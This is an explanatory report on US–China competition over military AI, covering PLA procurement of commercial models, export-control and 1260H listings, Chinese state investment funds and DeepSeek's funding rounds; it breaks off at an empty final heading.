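# US–China competition over military AI: state investment, technology transfer and espionage, and the effect on safety cooperation

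## What are the two countries competing over, and what is technology transfer?

The United States and China are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI), and each government treats it as a source of military and economic strength. Private companies build most of it. Nvidia designs the chips, firms such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek make the models that run on them, and all of these companies raise money, hire staff, buy equipment or look for customers abroad. So the two countries compete to build better systems, and each tries to keep the other from getting its technology.

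Technology transfer is the movement of equipment, know-how, data or software from one party to another through sale, investment, hiring, publication or theft. Most of it is ordinary business, and much of the dispute between the US and China is over which parts of that business should stay legal.

### What armed forces want from AI

Armed forces collect far more material from satellites, drones, radars and intercepted messages than their analysts can look at. Software can sort this material and flag a ship or vehicle for a person to examine, or go further and propose targets. Armed forces also want AI to steer drones individually or in swarms, attack and defend computer networks, predict which supplies a unit will run short of, and compare plans.

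Both militaries have published documents that show what they want from AI. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, examines thousands of requests for proposal that the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, issued in 2023 and 2024. The requests concern command, communications, cyber operations, intelligence, surveillance and targeting. Some asked for facial and gait recognition, and others for tools that make and detect deepfakes. CSET connects these technologies with base security and psychological warfare. The PLA is also testing AI for uncrewed combat vehicles and ship tracking, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. In Chinese doctrine, this work leads to "intelligentization", the last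 of three overlapping phases described in CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks*. It follows mechanization and "informatization", the use of information technology for command and precision strikes.

The US Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Pentagon, named seven lead projects in its January 2026 AI strategy. Swarm Forge pairs elite combat units with technology companies to find new ways to use AI in combat and to counter it. Agent Network develops AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves) for battle management. The trade news site ExecutiveGov also lists Ender's Foundry, a simulation project.

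The overlap is clear, but a request for proposal shows only what an army hoped to buy, and a strategy shows only what a ministry hoped to start. Neither is evidence that a system works or that troops have it.

### Why the same technology serves both

An AI chip performs a huge number of simple calculations at once, and it does the same kind of calculation whether it is recommending a film or tracing the outline of a destroyer. Models can be switched between civilian and military uses almost as easily. Training a model produces a very large set of numbers, called the model weights. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and fine-tune it, which means training it a little more on their own examples.

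In *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, Luong (2024) told the commission, which advises Congress, that most AI systems can be customised in this way. Her example was 4Paradigm, a Chinese company with products for both civilian and military use. In 2020, the PLA gave it a contract for software to support decision-making and human-machine teaming. Such products are usually called dual-use technology.

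Dual use has limits, because a commercial model still needs military data and someone has to connect it to sensors, radios and weapons. But dual use makes rules hard to write. A customs officer cannot tell a military chip from a civilian one by looking at it, so the rules have to depend on who the buyer is and what the buyer intends to do with it.

### What moves, and when the law is broken

A transfer is lawful if no rule forbids it or if the government has licensed it. Export controls require a licence to send listed goods, software or technology to certain places, users or uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers US export controls on dual-use goods. A buyer who pays full price for chips but routes them through a third country under a false declaration has broken the licensing rules, though not stolen from the manufacturer, and can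 face civil or criminal penalties.

Espionage is a different wrong because the owner never agreed to the transfer. To prove economic espionage under the US Economic Espionage Act of 1996, prosecutors must show that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or its agent. Stealing trade secrets for private gain is a separate offence under the same law, so a conviction for it does not prove that a state was involved. A theft can also break several laws at once, as when an employee sends stolen designs abroad without the export licence they required.

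Chips are the most tangible technology being transferred. Whether a sale is lawful depends on the chip model and the date. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, note that DeepSeek relied for its V3 and R1 models on the H800, a chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market to comply with the American limits of the time. A later licence requirement on another Nvidia chip, the H20, led to an inventory charge of several billion dollars. The unlawful route is diversion, which means sending controlled goods to a user or country other than the one declared. Through remote access, a customer can also use chips in another country's data centre, and so obtain compute, the processing power for training and running models, without importing anything.

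A model's weights are a computer file, and many developers let anyone download theirs. Armies and their suppliers can therefore obtain these open-weight models without espionage. Alibaba released more than 100 of them in 2024 from a single family, Qwen 2.5. Jin and colleagues found that developers in both countries widely adopted Chinese models and that Chinese developers made extensive use of American ones, so open release transfers technology in both directions. If a company keeps its weights secret, others can obtain them only with its consent or by theft, through a break-in or an insider. Distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, is harder to classify because the copier may be a paying customer who breaks the seller's terms of use without accessing the weights.

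Know-how spreads when researchers publish papers, students go abroad and companies hire from rivals, and nearly all of this is legal. But an export can take place without anything crossing a border. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Entity List FAQs* (2016, last updated November 2025) explains that giving controlled source code or technology to certain foreign nationals inside the United States may count as a "deemed export" and need a licence. Those same people may buy hardware in an American shop without a licence, and need one only to take it home. An engineer who copies an employer's confidential files before moving to a new job falls under trade-secret law instead.

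Data matters because a model that recognises ships has to be trained on pictures of ships. Companies sell and license data, collect it through apps, and copy it from the public web, and hackers steal it from databases. Both governments restrict some of the legal trade. The US Justice Department has limited bulk transfers of Americans' sensitive personal data to China since April 2025, and China requires a security review before certain large sets of personal data leave the country.

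Technology often moves with investment. Luong lists gaining insight into another company's products, forming partnerships and locking out competitors among the reasons Chinese AI firms invest abroad, most often in the United States. Capital also flows from the United States to Chinese companies, 252 of which were listed on the three largest American stock exchanges in 2023. Such investments are lawful unless a screening rule blocks them. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign stakes in American businesses, while outbound investment screening limits what Americans may fund abroad. Violations usually involve making a forbidden investment or hiding who is behind a permitted one.

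### Military-civil fusion

Military-civil fusion is the Chinese Communist Party's policy of making civilian research and industry serve the armed forces, and vice versa. Its stated aim is to help turn the PLA into a world-class military. In January 2017, Xi Jinping, the party's general secretary, set up a commission under the party's Central Committee to coordinate the policy. One English translation of its name is the Central Integrated Military and Civilian Development Commission.

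The policy was partly a response to weaknesses in China's defense sector. State-owned arms companies held a near monopoly, procurement was slow and sometimes corrupt, and private firms contributed little. The policy also draws somewhat on the American example, as Chinese researchers studied how the Pentagon works with commercial companies through bodies such as the Defense Innovation Unit. However, the Chinese government can demand information and help from a company more forcefully than the American government can.

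The Pentagon stresses concealment. Its June 2026 press release, quoted in Baker McKenzie's *US Government Updates 1260H List of Chinese Military Companies*, describes a strategy for obtaining technology from companies, universities and research programmes "that appear to be civilian entities". This account and the Chinese one could both be true, but a national policy is poor evidence about any particular firm. Analysts disagree about how well the policy works. Some think it produced real gains in the 2010s, while others point to legal and bureaucratic obstacles that still keep private suppliers out.

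### The Entity List and the 1260H list

Two American lists turn such suspicions into legal consequences, and press reports often call either of them a "blacklist". They do different things.

The Entity List, which the US Bureau of Industry and Security has published since 1997, names foreign organisations and people to whom exports need a licence. At first it concerned weapons of mass destruction. Under the bureau's current regulation, a party can be listed if there is a reasonable belief that it is involved in activities contrary to American national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved, even if it has broken no export rule. For many entries, the licence requirement covers every item under American export jurisdiction, and officials most commonly presume that they will refuse a licence.

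But the list mainly restricts exports. American companies may still do business with listed companies, and bank transfers are not in themselves forbidden, though the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advises caution with any transaction. A listing also doesn't automatically cover a company's legally separate subsidiaries, unless they act as a front. BIS tried to close that gap in September 2025 with a rule covering affiliates at least half owned by listed parties, but suspended the rule that November. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension until 10 January 2027.

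The 1260H list, named after a section of a US defence law for 2021, is the Pentagon's list of "Chinese military companies" that operate directly or indirectly in the United States. A company qualifies if it is owned by, controlled by or affiliated with certain Chinese military, security or government bodies, or if it is a "military-civil fusion contributor" to the Chinese defence industry.

The Department of Defense's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026) shows how loose a listed company's connection to the military may be. It lists Alibaba for indirect affiliation with the state body that supervises government-owned companies and for affiliation with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, and it gives the same grounds for Baidu. Neither entry mentions a weapon, a military contract or a PLA unit. The Pentagon may have more evidence, since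 the law requires it to publish only the unclassified part of the list, but the published grounds do not show that either company works for the PLA. *Pentagon blacklist raises spectre of investment curbs for Chinese tech firms* (Liu, 2026) reported that both firms strongly reject the label. China's foreign ministry accused Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security".

A 1260H listing does not by itself stop private Americans from trading with a company or buying its shares. According to WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026), the list began as a way to "name and shame", and Congress has since attached penalties. From 30 June 2026 the Pentagon may not sign, renew or extend procurement contracts with listed companies or firms they control. From 30 June 2027 it may not buy goods or services that include theirs, with an exception for components.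 The president must also report to Congress on whether listed companies belong on a separate Treasury list of companies whose securities Americans may not trade. The Pentagon has so far defended its listings successfully in court, under a standard of review by which judges generally defer to federal agencies.

China has a comparable export-control list. In April 2025 its commerce ministry added 16 American entities to the list and banned sales of dual-use goods to them. The ministry later suspended the ban, and Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reports that it extended the suspension by two months in November 2026. Exporters must still apply for licences.

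### A short timeline

- 2017: China's government issues its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which aims to make the country the global centre of AI by 2030.
- August 2018: a new American law, the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act, widens the powers of CFIUS.
- October 2022: BIS restricts China's access to advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them.
- August 2023: President Joe Biden orders limits on American private investment in Chinese AI and other sensitive technologies.
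- October 2025: China announces export controls on rare earths, metals that electronics makers need, with worldwide reach.
- November 2025: China agrees to suspend those controls in exchange for the one-year pause in the American affiliates rule, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*.
- December 2025: the United States writes its outbound investment limits into law.
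- June 2026: the Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu and 63 other entities to the 1260H list, and two weeks later China restricts 56 American ones, a likely reply according to Arnold & Porter's *China Imposes Export Control and Government Procurement Restrictions on Designated U.S. Companies* (2026).
- November 2026: each government extends its suspensions into January 2027.

### The dispute over the words "arms race"

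American politicians and executives often call this competition a race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) collects examples. President Donald Trump has written "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, to develop artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most mental tasks). Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has called for actions that "slow geopolitical rivals". The reasoning is that whoever first builds AI far beyond human ability might dominate the rest of the world, which would make coming second a disaster.

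Rendall and colleagues accept that the stakes could be that high but draw the opposite conclusion. They argue that at most one side can win a race, and it might not be the United States. They also think racing makes war more likely, because it encourages states to automate decisions about nuclear weapons, and because nobody can count AI capability the way they count missiles, so each side may misjudge the balance or fear that it is about to shift. Finally, they argue that developers in a hurry neglect safety, and that people could lose control of the technology altogether. Some critics add that calling the competition a race is itself harmful, because a government that believes it is in a race will behave accordingly.

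They also question the premise, because they think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. Official Chinese statements are mixed. The 2017 plan calls AI "a new focus of international competition", while Xi urged open-source development and sharing in a 2026 speech. Speeches and plans are weak evidence of what either government would do if it thought it could gain a decisive lead.

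People disagree partly because they use "arms race" to describe two different contests. The two militaries are clearly seeking similar tools with each other in mind, and the phrase describes that fairly, if loosely. The claim that both states are sprinting towards superintelligence is much stronger, and the case that China is doing so is weak. The value of winning that race would also depend on how long the lead lasted. Rendall and colleagues cite some analysts who believe espionage would soon erase it, which would make speed less valuable and protecting secrets more valuable.

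## How does Chinese state money reach AI companies?

Much of the Chinese state's support for AI companies is investment, which usually passes through several funds before reaching a company. The standard vehicle is the government guidance fund, which starts with public money and draws in other capital for industries the state favours. Ministries, provinces and cities all run guidance funds, and large state-owned companies run similar ones.

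### How a guidance fund works

*Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024) explains that a guidance fund is typically a limited partnership. A government puts in money from its budget, which comes from taxes and land sales. Limited partners, who invest but do not manage, add more. A general partner chooses the investments, and because it is typically a government agency, the state keeps a veto. The limited partners' money is called "social capital", which sounds private, but these partners are frequently state-owned enterprises or state banks, so the outside money a fund attracts may also be public.

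The fund can buy shares in companies itself, but more often it invests in other funds, whose managers pick the companies. Beraja and colleagues found that 73% of the money took this indirect route. They had to follow the money through as many as four layers of ownership to link more than 90% of it to firms that produce something.

Most funds also face conditions on where they invest, in which industries, and at what stage of a company's growth. A city may require a sub-fund to invest a certain amount in local companies, restrict it to robotics or chips, or ask it to back young firms. Local officials care a lot about local investment because they want jobs and tax revenue, and in some cases a share of the money for themselves. If a company later lists on a stock exchange or is bought, the fund can sell its shares and pay its partners.

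Chinese state money can reach AI companies through a chain of investment funds, as it did with DeepSeek. The Ministry of Finance is the largest shareholder in the third phase of the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, the state chip fund often called the Big Fund. That phase has a registered capital of 344 billion yuan (1 billion yuan is about $150 million). According to *中网投、中移动链长基金、国智投的 AI 项目投资统计* (2026), a tally by the Chinese investment newsletter 战投观察, the chip fund put 60 billion yuan into the National AI Industry Investment Fund as its only limited partner. The AI fund then paid about 980 million yuan for 0.28% of DeepSeek. DeepSeek can spend that money on chips or engineers, and the ministry gets an indirect claim on a small share of the company's future profits.

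### The main funds

| Fund | Founders | Size | Known AI holdings |
|---|---|---|---|
| National AI Industry Investment Fund | Industry and finance ministries, 2025 | 60.06 billion yuan | About 16 investments, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, iFlytek and the video generator Kling AI |
| China Internet Investment Fund | Internet regulator and finance ministry, 2017 | 100 billion yuan planned, 30.1 billion paid in | At least 36 of 100 companies, including the robot maker Unitree and the chip designer MetaX |
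| China Mobile's industry fund | The state-owned telecoms company, 2022 | 26 billion yuan | About 43 of 58 investments, counting quantum computing and robotics; they include Unitree and the chip designer Moore Threads |
| Chip fund, third phase | Finance ministry, state banks and others, 2024 | 344 billion yuan | Mainly chip companies, plus the national AI fund |

Adding up the fund sizes in the second-to-last column would count the AI fund's money twice, because it came out of the chip fund. A fund's size also doesn't show how much companies have received. 战投观察 calculated from company registrations and press reports that the AI fund's disclosed investments in its first 21 months came to about 5.4 billion yuan, less than a tenth of its capital. An industry ministry official said in October 2026 that the fund had backed a batch of good projects, but did not name them or give a total.

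Local funds are each smaller, but there are far more of them. Shanghai alone set up an AI fund of about 22.5 billion yuan in 2024. State-owned companies invest partly to get suppliers. China Mobile's fund backed a quantum computing company that already sold to China Mobile's cloud business, and the two then began joint research.

### Golden shares

A golden share is a small stake, typically 1%, that carries rights out of proportion to its size. The holder usually appoints a director and may also be able to veto certain decisions. The rights depend on the company's articles and its agreement with the holder, which companies seldom publish.

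The China Internet Investment Fund holds several golden shares. It owns 1% of a subsidiary of ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, and appoints one of the subsidiary's three directors. The subsidiary holds key licences for ByteDance's short-video business in China. ByteDance says the stake does not affect its operations abroad. The fund paid only 10.7 million yuan for a similar 1% stake at the social media company Sina. In 2023 it took golden shares in two Alibaba units that control a video site and a browser company.

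These sums are too small to finance anything. The state was buying board seats at companies that decide what hundreds of millions of people watch and read, so golden shares are more a means of media control than of AI funding. But the same fund also finances AI start-ups, and a stake that looks ordinary could carry special rights that outsiders cannot see.

### DeepSeek's two rounds

DeepSeek built the models that made it famous without money from the state or any other outside investor. High-Flyer, a hedge fund that DeepSeek's founder Liang Wenfeng also started, was its only funder until 2026 (Dina, 2026, *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*).

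*How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's first outside round closed in June 2026 at roughly 50 billion yuan, with its founder, Liang, the largest investor at about 20 billion of his own. The internet company Tencent put in around 10 billion and the battery maker CATL around 5 billion. State investors supplied only about 2%, essentially the national AI fund's 980 million yuan. In May, while talks were still under way, *DeepSeek and China's AI boom are increasingly powered by state money* (Lazarus, 2026) had named the chip fund as the lead investor.

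According to The Standard's *China's DeepSeek closes over US$7 billion funding with unusual deal structure*, investors had to put their money into a partnership that Liang manages instead of directly into DeepSeek, could not sell their stakes for five years and got no voting rights. The one exception was the national AI fund, which bought its shares directly.

A second round began within weeks. DeepSeek first sought 50 billion yuan but raised about 105.5 billion (nearly $16 billion) at a valuation of 615.5 billion yuan, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*. State investors supplied about 27% of the money, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding*, which 智东西's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026) summarised for Chinese readers. DeepSeek has not confirmed the amounts, but company registrations filed in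 November closely match the reported list of investors.

According to those filings, as detailed in *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (杨, 2026), China Mobile and an arm of the state-backed broker CITIC Securities each supplied 7.65% of the new money, or about 8 billion yuan. A fund linked to the insurer China Life supplied 4.8%, and China Telecom 2.9%. The investment bank CICC also took part, and the national AI fund reportedly added 1 billion yuan.

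DeepSeek doubled its fundraising target partly because of the price of hardware. During the four months of fundraising, the Chinese price of a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips rose from about 15 million yuan to 19 million, according to Zhidongxi (智东西). The company also wanted a reserve in case the AI boom collapsed.

Liang kept control of DeepSeek because of how the second round was structured. The 31 new investors are limited partners in a partnership that owns 17.3% of DeepSeek. The partnership is run by its general partner, a company in which Liang holds 99%. The investors therefore own the economic value of the partnership's stake, but Liang controls its votes. IT之家's *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026) puts Liang's combined direct and indirect holding at about 67.4%, just above the two-thirds majority that Chinese company law requires for changing a company's articles or approving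 a merger.

State investors appear to have had little bargaining power with DeepSeek. The company screened prospective backers, shared little information and mostly refused to discuss terms, according to people who spoke to Yang. At least one state investor stayed out because its rules did not allow the deal's structure.

### How Zhipu and Moonshot compare

Zhipu, which grew out of Tsinghua University, took money from local governments earlier and more openly than DeepSeek. In March 2025 alone, it announced investments from state-backed entities in Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu. It listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and was worth about $95 billion that June, more than DeepSeek at the time. Listed companies have to disclose their large shareholders, so outsiders can check the state's stakes in Zhipu more easily than those in DeepSeek.

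Moonshot, the maker of the Kimi models, relied at first on private backers such as Alibaba. Lazarus describes a $700 million round in January 2026 that valued it at $10 billion. By June its valuation had reached $30 billion. 战投观察 reports that the national AI fund has since led a round of more than $3.5 billion, though the fund's own contribution is not public. Chinese officials have told Moonshot to get clearance before accepting American capital, which makes domestic investors more important to it.

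The largest state investments in DeepSeek and Moonshot came after the companies had succeeded, so this money helped them grow but could not have caused their initial success.

### Help that is not cash

Several cities also issue vouchers that cover part of the cost of renting computing power. Shanghai announced 600 million yuan of these vouchers in 2025. Some provinces have cut electricity prices for data centres that use Chinese chips.

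There is dispute over how far such aid explains the low prices of Chinese models. A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party alleges that state funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised compute keep leading Chinese developers running despite heavy losses. The DeepSeek filings show that the state funding is real. The losses are weaker evidence that developers depend on it, because American developers have also lost billions, which private investors covered.

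Government orders may matter as much as investment. Beraja and colleagues put Chinese government purchases of AI at $5.6 billion a year. In earlier work, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman found that contracts for facial recognition led companies to innovate more. Police contracts gave companies access to large amounts of video, and the companies could use what they learned from it in commercial products.

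### How much money, and how well spent?

State-linked investors now supply most of the capital in Chinese private equity, which is investment in companies not listed on a stock exchange. Chen (2026), in *How Beijing became China's biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips*, cites the data provider Zerone, which puts the state-affiliated share of committed capital at just under 79% in 2021 and more than 90% in 2025. The 90% figure covers every industry and measures the money investors have pledged to funds, not who owns the companies.

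Part of the increase in the state's share came from other investors leaving, since the share can rise in a shrinking market even if the state invests no more than before. Chen writes that Western venture capital and wealthy Chinese pulled back, and PitchBook data in Lazarus show that Chinese AI deals have totaled $10 billion to $11 billion a year since 2024, down from a peak of $23.3 billion in 2021.

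Estimates for AI alone differ widely. PitchBook counted fewer than 10 AI deals a year with government-linked investors before 2018 and more than 140 in 2025. Beraja and colleagues counted more than 20,000 transactions between 2000 and 2023, worth $184 billion, out of $912 billion that government funds invested in all industries. The $184 billion is a generous estimate because it includes stakes held through chains of other funds and any company whose registration mentions terms such as "big data" or "automation", including many that few people would call AI developers. Government funds put 23% of their money into AI and private funds put in 21%, which suggests the state favoured AI only slightly more than private investors did.

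The same study has the best evidence on results, which is fairly favourable. Before investment, firms chosen by private funds had produced about three times as much software as those chosen by government funds. Afterwards the state-backed firms grew faster, by around 500% by the end of 2023. Private investors also tended to follow the state. Of the 4,115 AI firms that received both kinds of money, about 71% got the government's first. Private investors were much more likely to follow when a government fund had picked the company directly than when it had invested through another fund, so they seem to have responded to the government's choice of company as well as to its money.

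However, growth from a low base can easily look impressive. If a state-backed firm goes from 10 programs to 60 while a privately backed one goes from 30 to 120, the first has grown faster but still has half as many. In the study, too, privately backed firms ended up with more software in total. The researchers could not assign investments at random, so government funds may have picked firms that would have grown anyway, or firms with good connections. The number of programs is also a poor measure of their quality, and the data end in 2023, when the boom in large language models had barely begun. SCCEI, a Stanford research centre, summarised the study in *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, which concludes that it remains unclear whether the returns justify the cost.

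By October 2026, 36 of the 100 companies backed by the China Internet Investment Fund had gone public. The fund led a 600-million-yuan round for the voice technology company Unisound in 2018 and waited seven years for it to list in Hong Kong. It backed Unitree in 2022, four years before that company's listing. A listing shows that an investor can get its money out, but not whether China got better technology than it would have had otherwise.

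The failures can be large. Hongxin, a chip manufacturer in Wuhan, planned to spend about 128 billion yuan but ran out of money. It had not produced chips commercially when a district government took it over in 2020. In 2022, anti-corruption investigators opened cases against several people who had run the chip fund. CSET told a US congressional commission that guidance funds "have often faltered in practice" and that their long-term contribution was uncertain.

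Chinese officials have made similar complaints. The State Council General Office's *Promoting the High-Quality Development of Government Investment Funds* (2025) sets out remedies for three problems: local governments using funds to poach each other's companies, incompetent or timid managers, and officials meddling in individual investments. Funds may no longer exist just to attract companies to a city, according to KrASIA's *How will China's government investment funds evolve under new guidelines?*, and evaluators are to judge funds over longer periods, which should make managers less afraid of a single bad investment. Ouyang and Zhang (2026) report in *Govt funds for investment in reform focus* that another document, on where funds should invest, followed in January 2026. It is too early to tell whether any of this has changed how local officials behave.

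### What a state stake proves about control

State investors provided 27% of the money in DeepSeek's second round, but that bought only about 5% of the company, and the shares they hold through the partnership carry no votes. At the ByteDance subsidiary, a 1% stake was enough to appoint one director in three. The size of a stake is therefore a poor guide to influence. The articles of association and shareholder agreements would be a much better guide, but outsiders rarely get to read them.

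The Communist Party can have a presence in a company without owning shares. Its rules call for a Party organisation wherever at least three members work, and company law requires firms to accommodate one. In a state-owned enterprise, the Party committee discusses major decisions before the board does. In a private company, the Party organisation may do little beyond organising meetings, or it may have real influence. Founders have other reasons to stay on good terms with officials. DeepSeek, for instance, is preparing to list in Shanghai and needs regulators to approve the listing.

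The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires all Chinese organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work, regardless of who owns a company. A foreign customer worried about its data therefore gains little by choosing a firm with no state investor over a wholly state-owned one. It is not publicly known how often the authorities demand such cooperation from AI companies. An investment from a state fund also does not show that a company works for the PLA.

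In August 2025 the US government also agreed to become a shareholder in a technology company, taking about 10% of the chipmaker Intel without a seat on the board. Few people concluded that this gave it control of the company. American agencies can also compel companies to hand over data, but a company can challenge such an order in a court independent of the government. A Chinese company has no comparable protection, whether or not the state owns shares in it.

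## How do the two militaries draw on commercial AI firms?

American officials often argue that whatever China's civilian AI companies build will end up with the PLA. The PLA openly advertises many of its smaller contracts and publishes the winners, so its purchasing records are a better way to check this claim than a company's ownership, which is a poor guide.

### Who wins the PLA's AI contracts

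In CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, the largest public study of these records, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts awarded in 2023 and 2024. They searched for Chinese keywords, then had a language model judge whether each project involved AI. A person decided when the model disagreed with a second keyword search. Most notices name the winner and up to three bidders, and about three-quarters give a price.

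At least one contract went to each of 1,560 organisations. The researchers focused on the 338 that won at least two, and classified them by what they disclosed about their owners.

| Type of supplier | Organisations with two or more contracts | Total disclosed value | Average contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | 40 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| "Nontraditional vendors", which report no state owner | 243 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |
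| Universities and research institutes | 55 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |

Nontraditional vendors won 764 of the PLA's AI contracts, more than either of the other groups, but received only about a quarter of the money. State-owned companies received 63%. The biggest winner among them, the military radar maker China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, won 90 contracts. Newer suppliers have entered the PLA's AI market, but most large contracts still go to the established arms companies.

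"Nontraditional" is a loose label, though. The top vendor in that group, iFlytek Digital, won 20 contracts, including one for a speech-processing and translation system. The voice-recognition company iFlytek owned it until 2021, and iFlytek executives were among its later owners. Sichuan Tengden, which won six contracts, is privately owned but hardly a civilian company. A former fighter-jet designer from a state aircraft company founded it in 2016, two regional governments invested in it, and it sold the PLA Rocket Force a combat drone that has flown reconnaissance missions around Japan and Taiwan. The sale is one of the first known cases of a company outside the state sector supplying a complete weapon system, but it did not involve the military adopting consumer technology.

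Most of the 243 nontraditional vendors are small. About 208 have less than $10 million in registered capital, the sum that shareholders have committed. The typical vendor is therefore a specialist firm selling drones, simulators or image-analysis software rather than a famous AI developer.

The claim fits universities better. Shanghai Jiao Tong University won 15 contracts and Tsinghua University won seven, including one for software that generates virtual targets for testing AI on drones. Of the 51 universities with at least two contracts, 22 were rated "medium" or "low" risk in an Australian database of Chinese universities' military ties or were missing from it. These contracts were for applied work with clear military uses, not basic research.

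The notices leave out everything classified, which probably includes the most important systems, and a batch from early 2023 is missing. The study also defines AI broadly, with words such as "data", "server" and "experiment" counting towards a match. The 2,090 contracts with a price add up to $535.5 million over two years, a tiny part of a defence budget of several hundred billion dollars a year. The number of notices from May to December rose from 1,039 in 2023 to 1,249 in 2024, an increase of 20%, although the study gives 16%. An award shows only that someone got a contract, not that the product worked or that any unit uses it.

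McFaul and colleagues say it is unclear whether military-civil fusion brought in the new suppliers. China's technology industry grew enormously over the same years, and some of these companies might have sold to the army without the policy.

### What the PLA asks for

The PLA's requests for proposal give a fuller picture of what it wants. Probasco and colleagues examined more than 9,000 of them. One was for a system to control over 80 aircraft at once across more than 200 miles. Others were for software to predict social unrest and political tension from news and social media, and many concerned finding American ships and submarines.

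None of the requests was for a major weapon. Most had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests that the PLA was experimenting and not yet equipping its forces. Probasco and colleagues think the requests were so explicit because the PLA wanted to reach commercial companies that had never worked with it. The documents have since gone offline, and the study does not cite them individually, so other researchers cannot easily check its interpretation.

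### DeepSeek in military tenders

Some requests name a particular commercial model. McFaul and Bresnick describe several for DeepSeek in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. In August 2025 a PLA unit wanted it for translation, document writing, and the analysis of flight paths and images. Another request involved a command system for a group of uncrewed vehicles, and a third involved "psychological attack" and propaganda. In March 2025 a unit in Anhui province sought a cyber range, a practice network for hackers and defenders, that would work with DeepSeek and offer "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration".

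The joint House report of November 2026 adds later examples of PLA purchasing. The report mainly covered American companies' use of Chinese models, according to *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), the House Select Committee on China's announcement of its release. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) reports that the investigators found a notice of 10 July for a cyber range with the same two phrases as the Anhui notice, so both may belong to one project. A notice from January 2026 was for servers that could run DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen for a command system. In May the PLA asked for comments on a project that would use DeepSeek, Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi and models from MiniMax on a network with no internet connection. The committees did not identify a live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek.

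These documents are good evidence that the PLA wants to use DeepSeek's models, but weak evidence that DeepSeek helps the PLA. The models are open-weight, so a military unit can install one on its own machines without contacting the developer. American companies do this with Chinese models. Airbnb told the House investigators that it ran customised versions of Qwen on servers in the United States and had neither paid a Chinese developer nor signed an agreement with one.

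An unnamed senior US State Department official went further in June 2025, alleging to Reuters that DeepSeek had willingly supported Chinese military and intelligence operations. The official cited more than 150 references to the company in procurement records. DeepSeek did not respond to Reuters. References in procurement records cannot show that DeepSeek helped willingly, and the US government has not published other evidence that does.

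### Zhipu and the PLA Cyberspace Force

An annex to the House report alleges that people associated with the 1st Bureau of the PLA Cyberspace Force visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees understand the bureau to handle signals intelligence, cyber espionage and electronic warfare. They have "moderate confidence" that the visits indicate a channel between the bureau and the company.

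The published evidence is thin. The contents page of the report from the House Homeland Security Committee and its partner shows that the Zhipu annex is less than a page long. According to IANS, the report does not describe what the visitors discussed. They could have been commissioning work, asking for technical help, or watching a sales presentation. There is also a classified annex that may contain more, but the public cannot assess it.

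IANS did not report a reply from Zhipu. Earlier, in January 2025, the US Commerce Department accused the company of advancing China's military modernisation through AI research and put it on the Entity List. Zhipu said the decision had no factual basis. Separately from the alleged visits, a PLA notice from October 2024 requested Zhipu's GLM models for a military office network. As with DeepSeek, the notice does not show that Zhipu took part.

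### American models in Chinese military research

Chinese military researchers have also used an openly released American model. In November 2024 Reuters reported on a paper in which Chinese researchers, several of them from the PLA's Academy of Military Science, described building a military chatbot called ChatBIT. They fine-tuned Llama, a model that the American company Meta lets anyone download, on military dialogues. Meta replied that the use was unauthorised and broke its terms, which forbade military applications, but it could not enforce them against a laboratory in Beijing that already had the weights. A few days later, Meta allowed American defence agencies and their contractors to use Llama.

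Research papers show what researchers are trying to build, but they are not evidence that the military has fielded it. Experts from the academy and the wider PLA want large models that plan missions and combine satellite data with intercepted communications, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *PRC's Adaptation of Open-Source LLM for Military and Security Purposes*.

Recorded Future, a company that sells security intelligence, judges in *Artificial Eyes* that the foreign models used for Chinese military intelligence work "very likely" include some from Meta and OpenAI. Its evidence includes patent applications, such as one from December 2024 in which a state-owned defence institute proposed training a model on satellite, signals and human intelligence. This is weaker evidence than the ChatBIT paper, because patent applications describe designs that may never be built and "very likely"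 is the company's own estimate.

### Why the PLA may struggle to use what it buys

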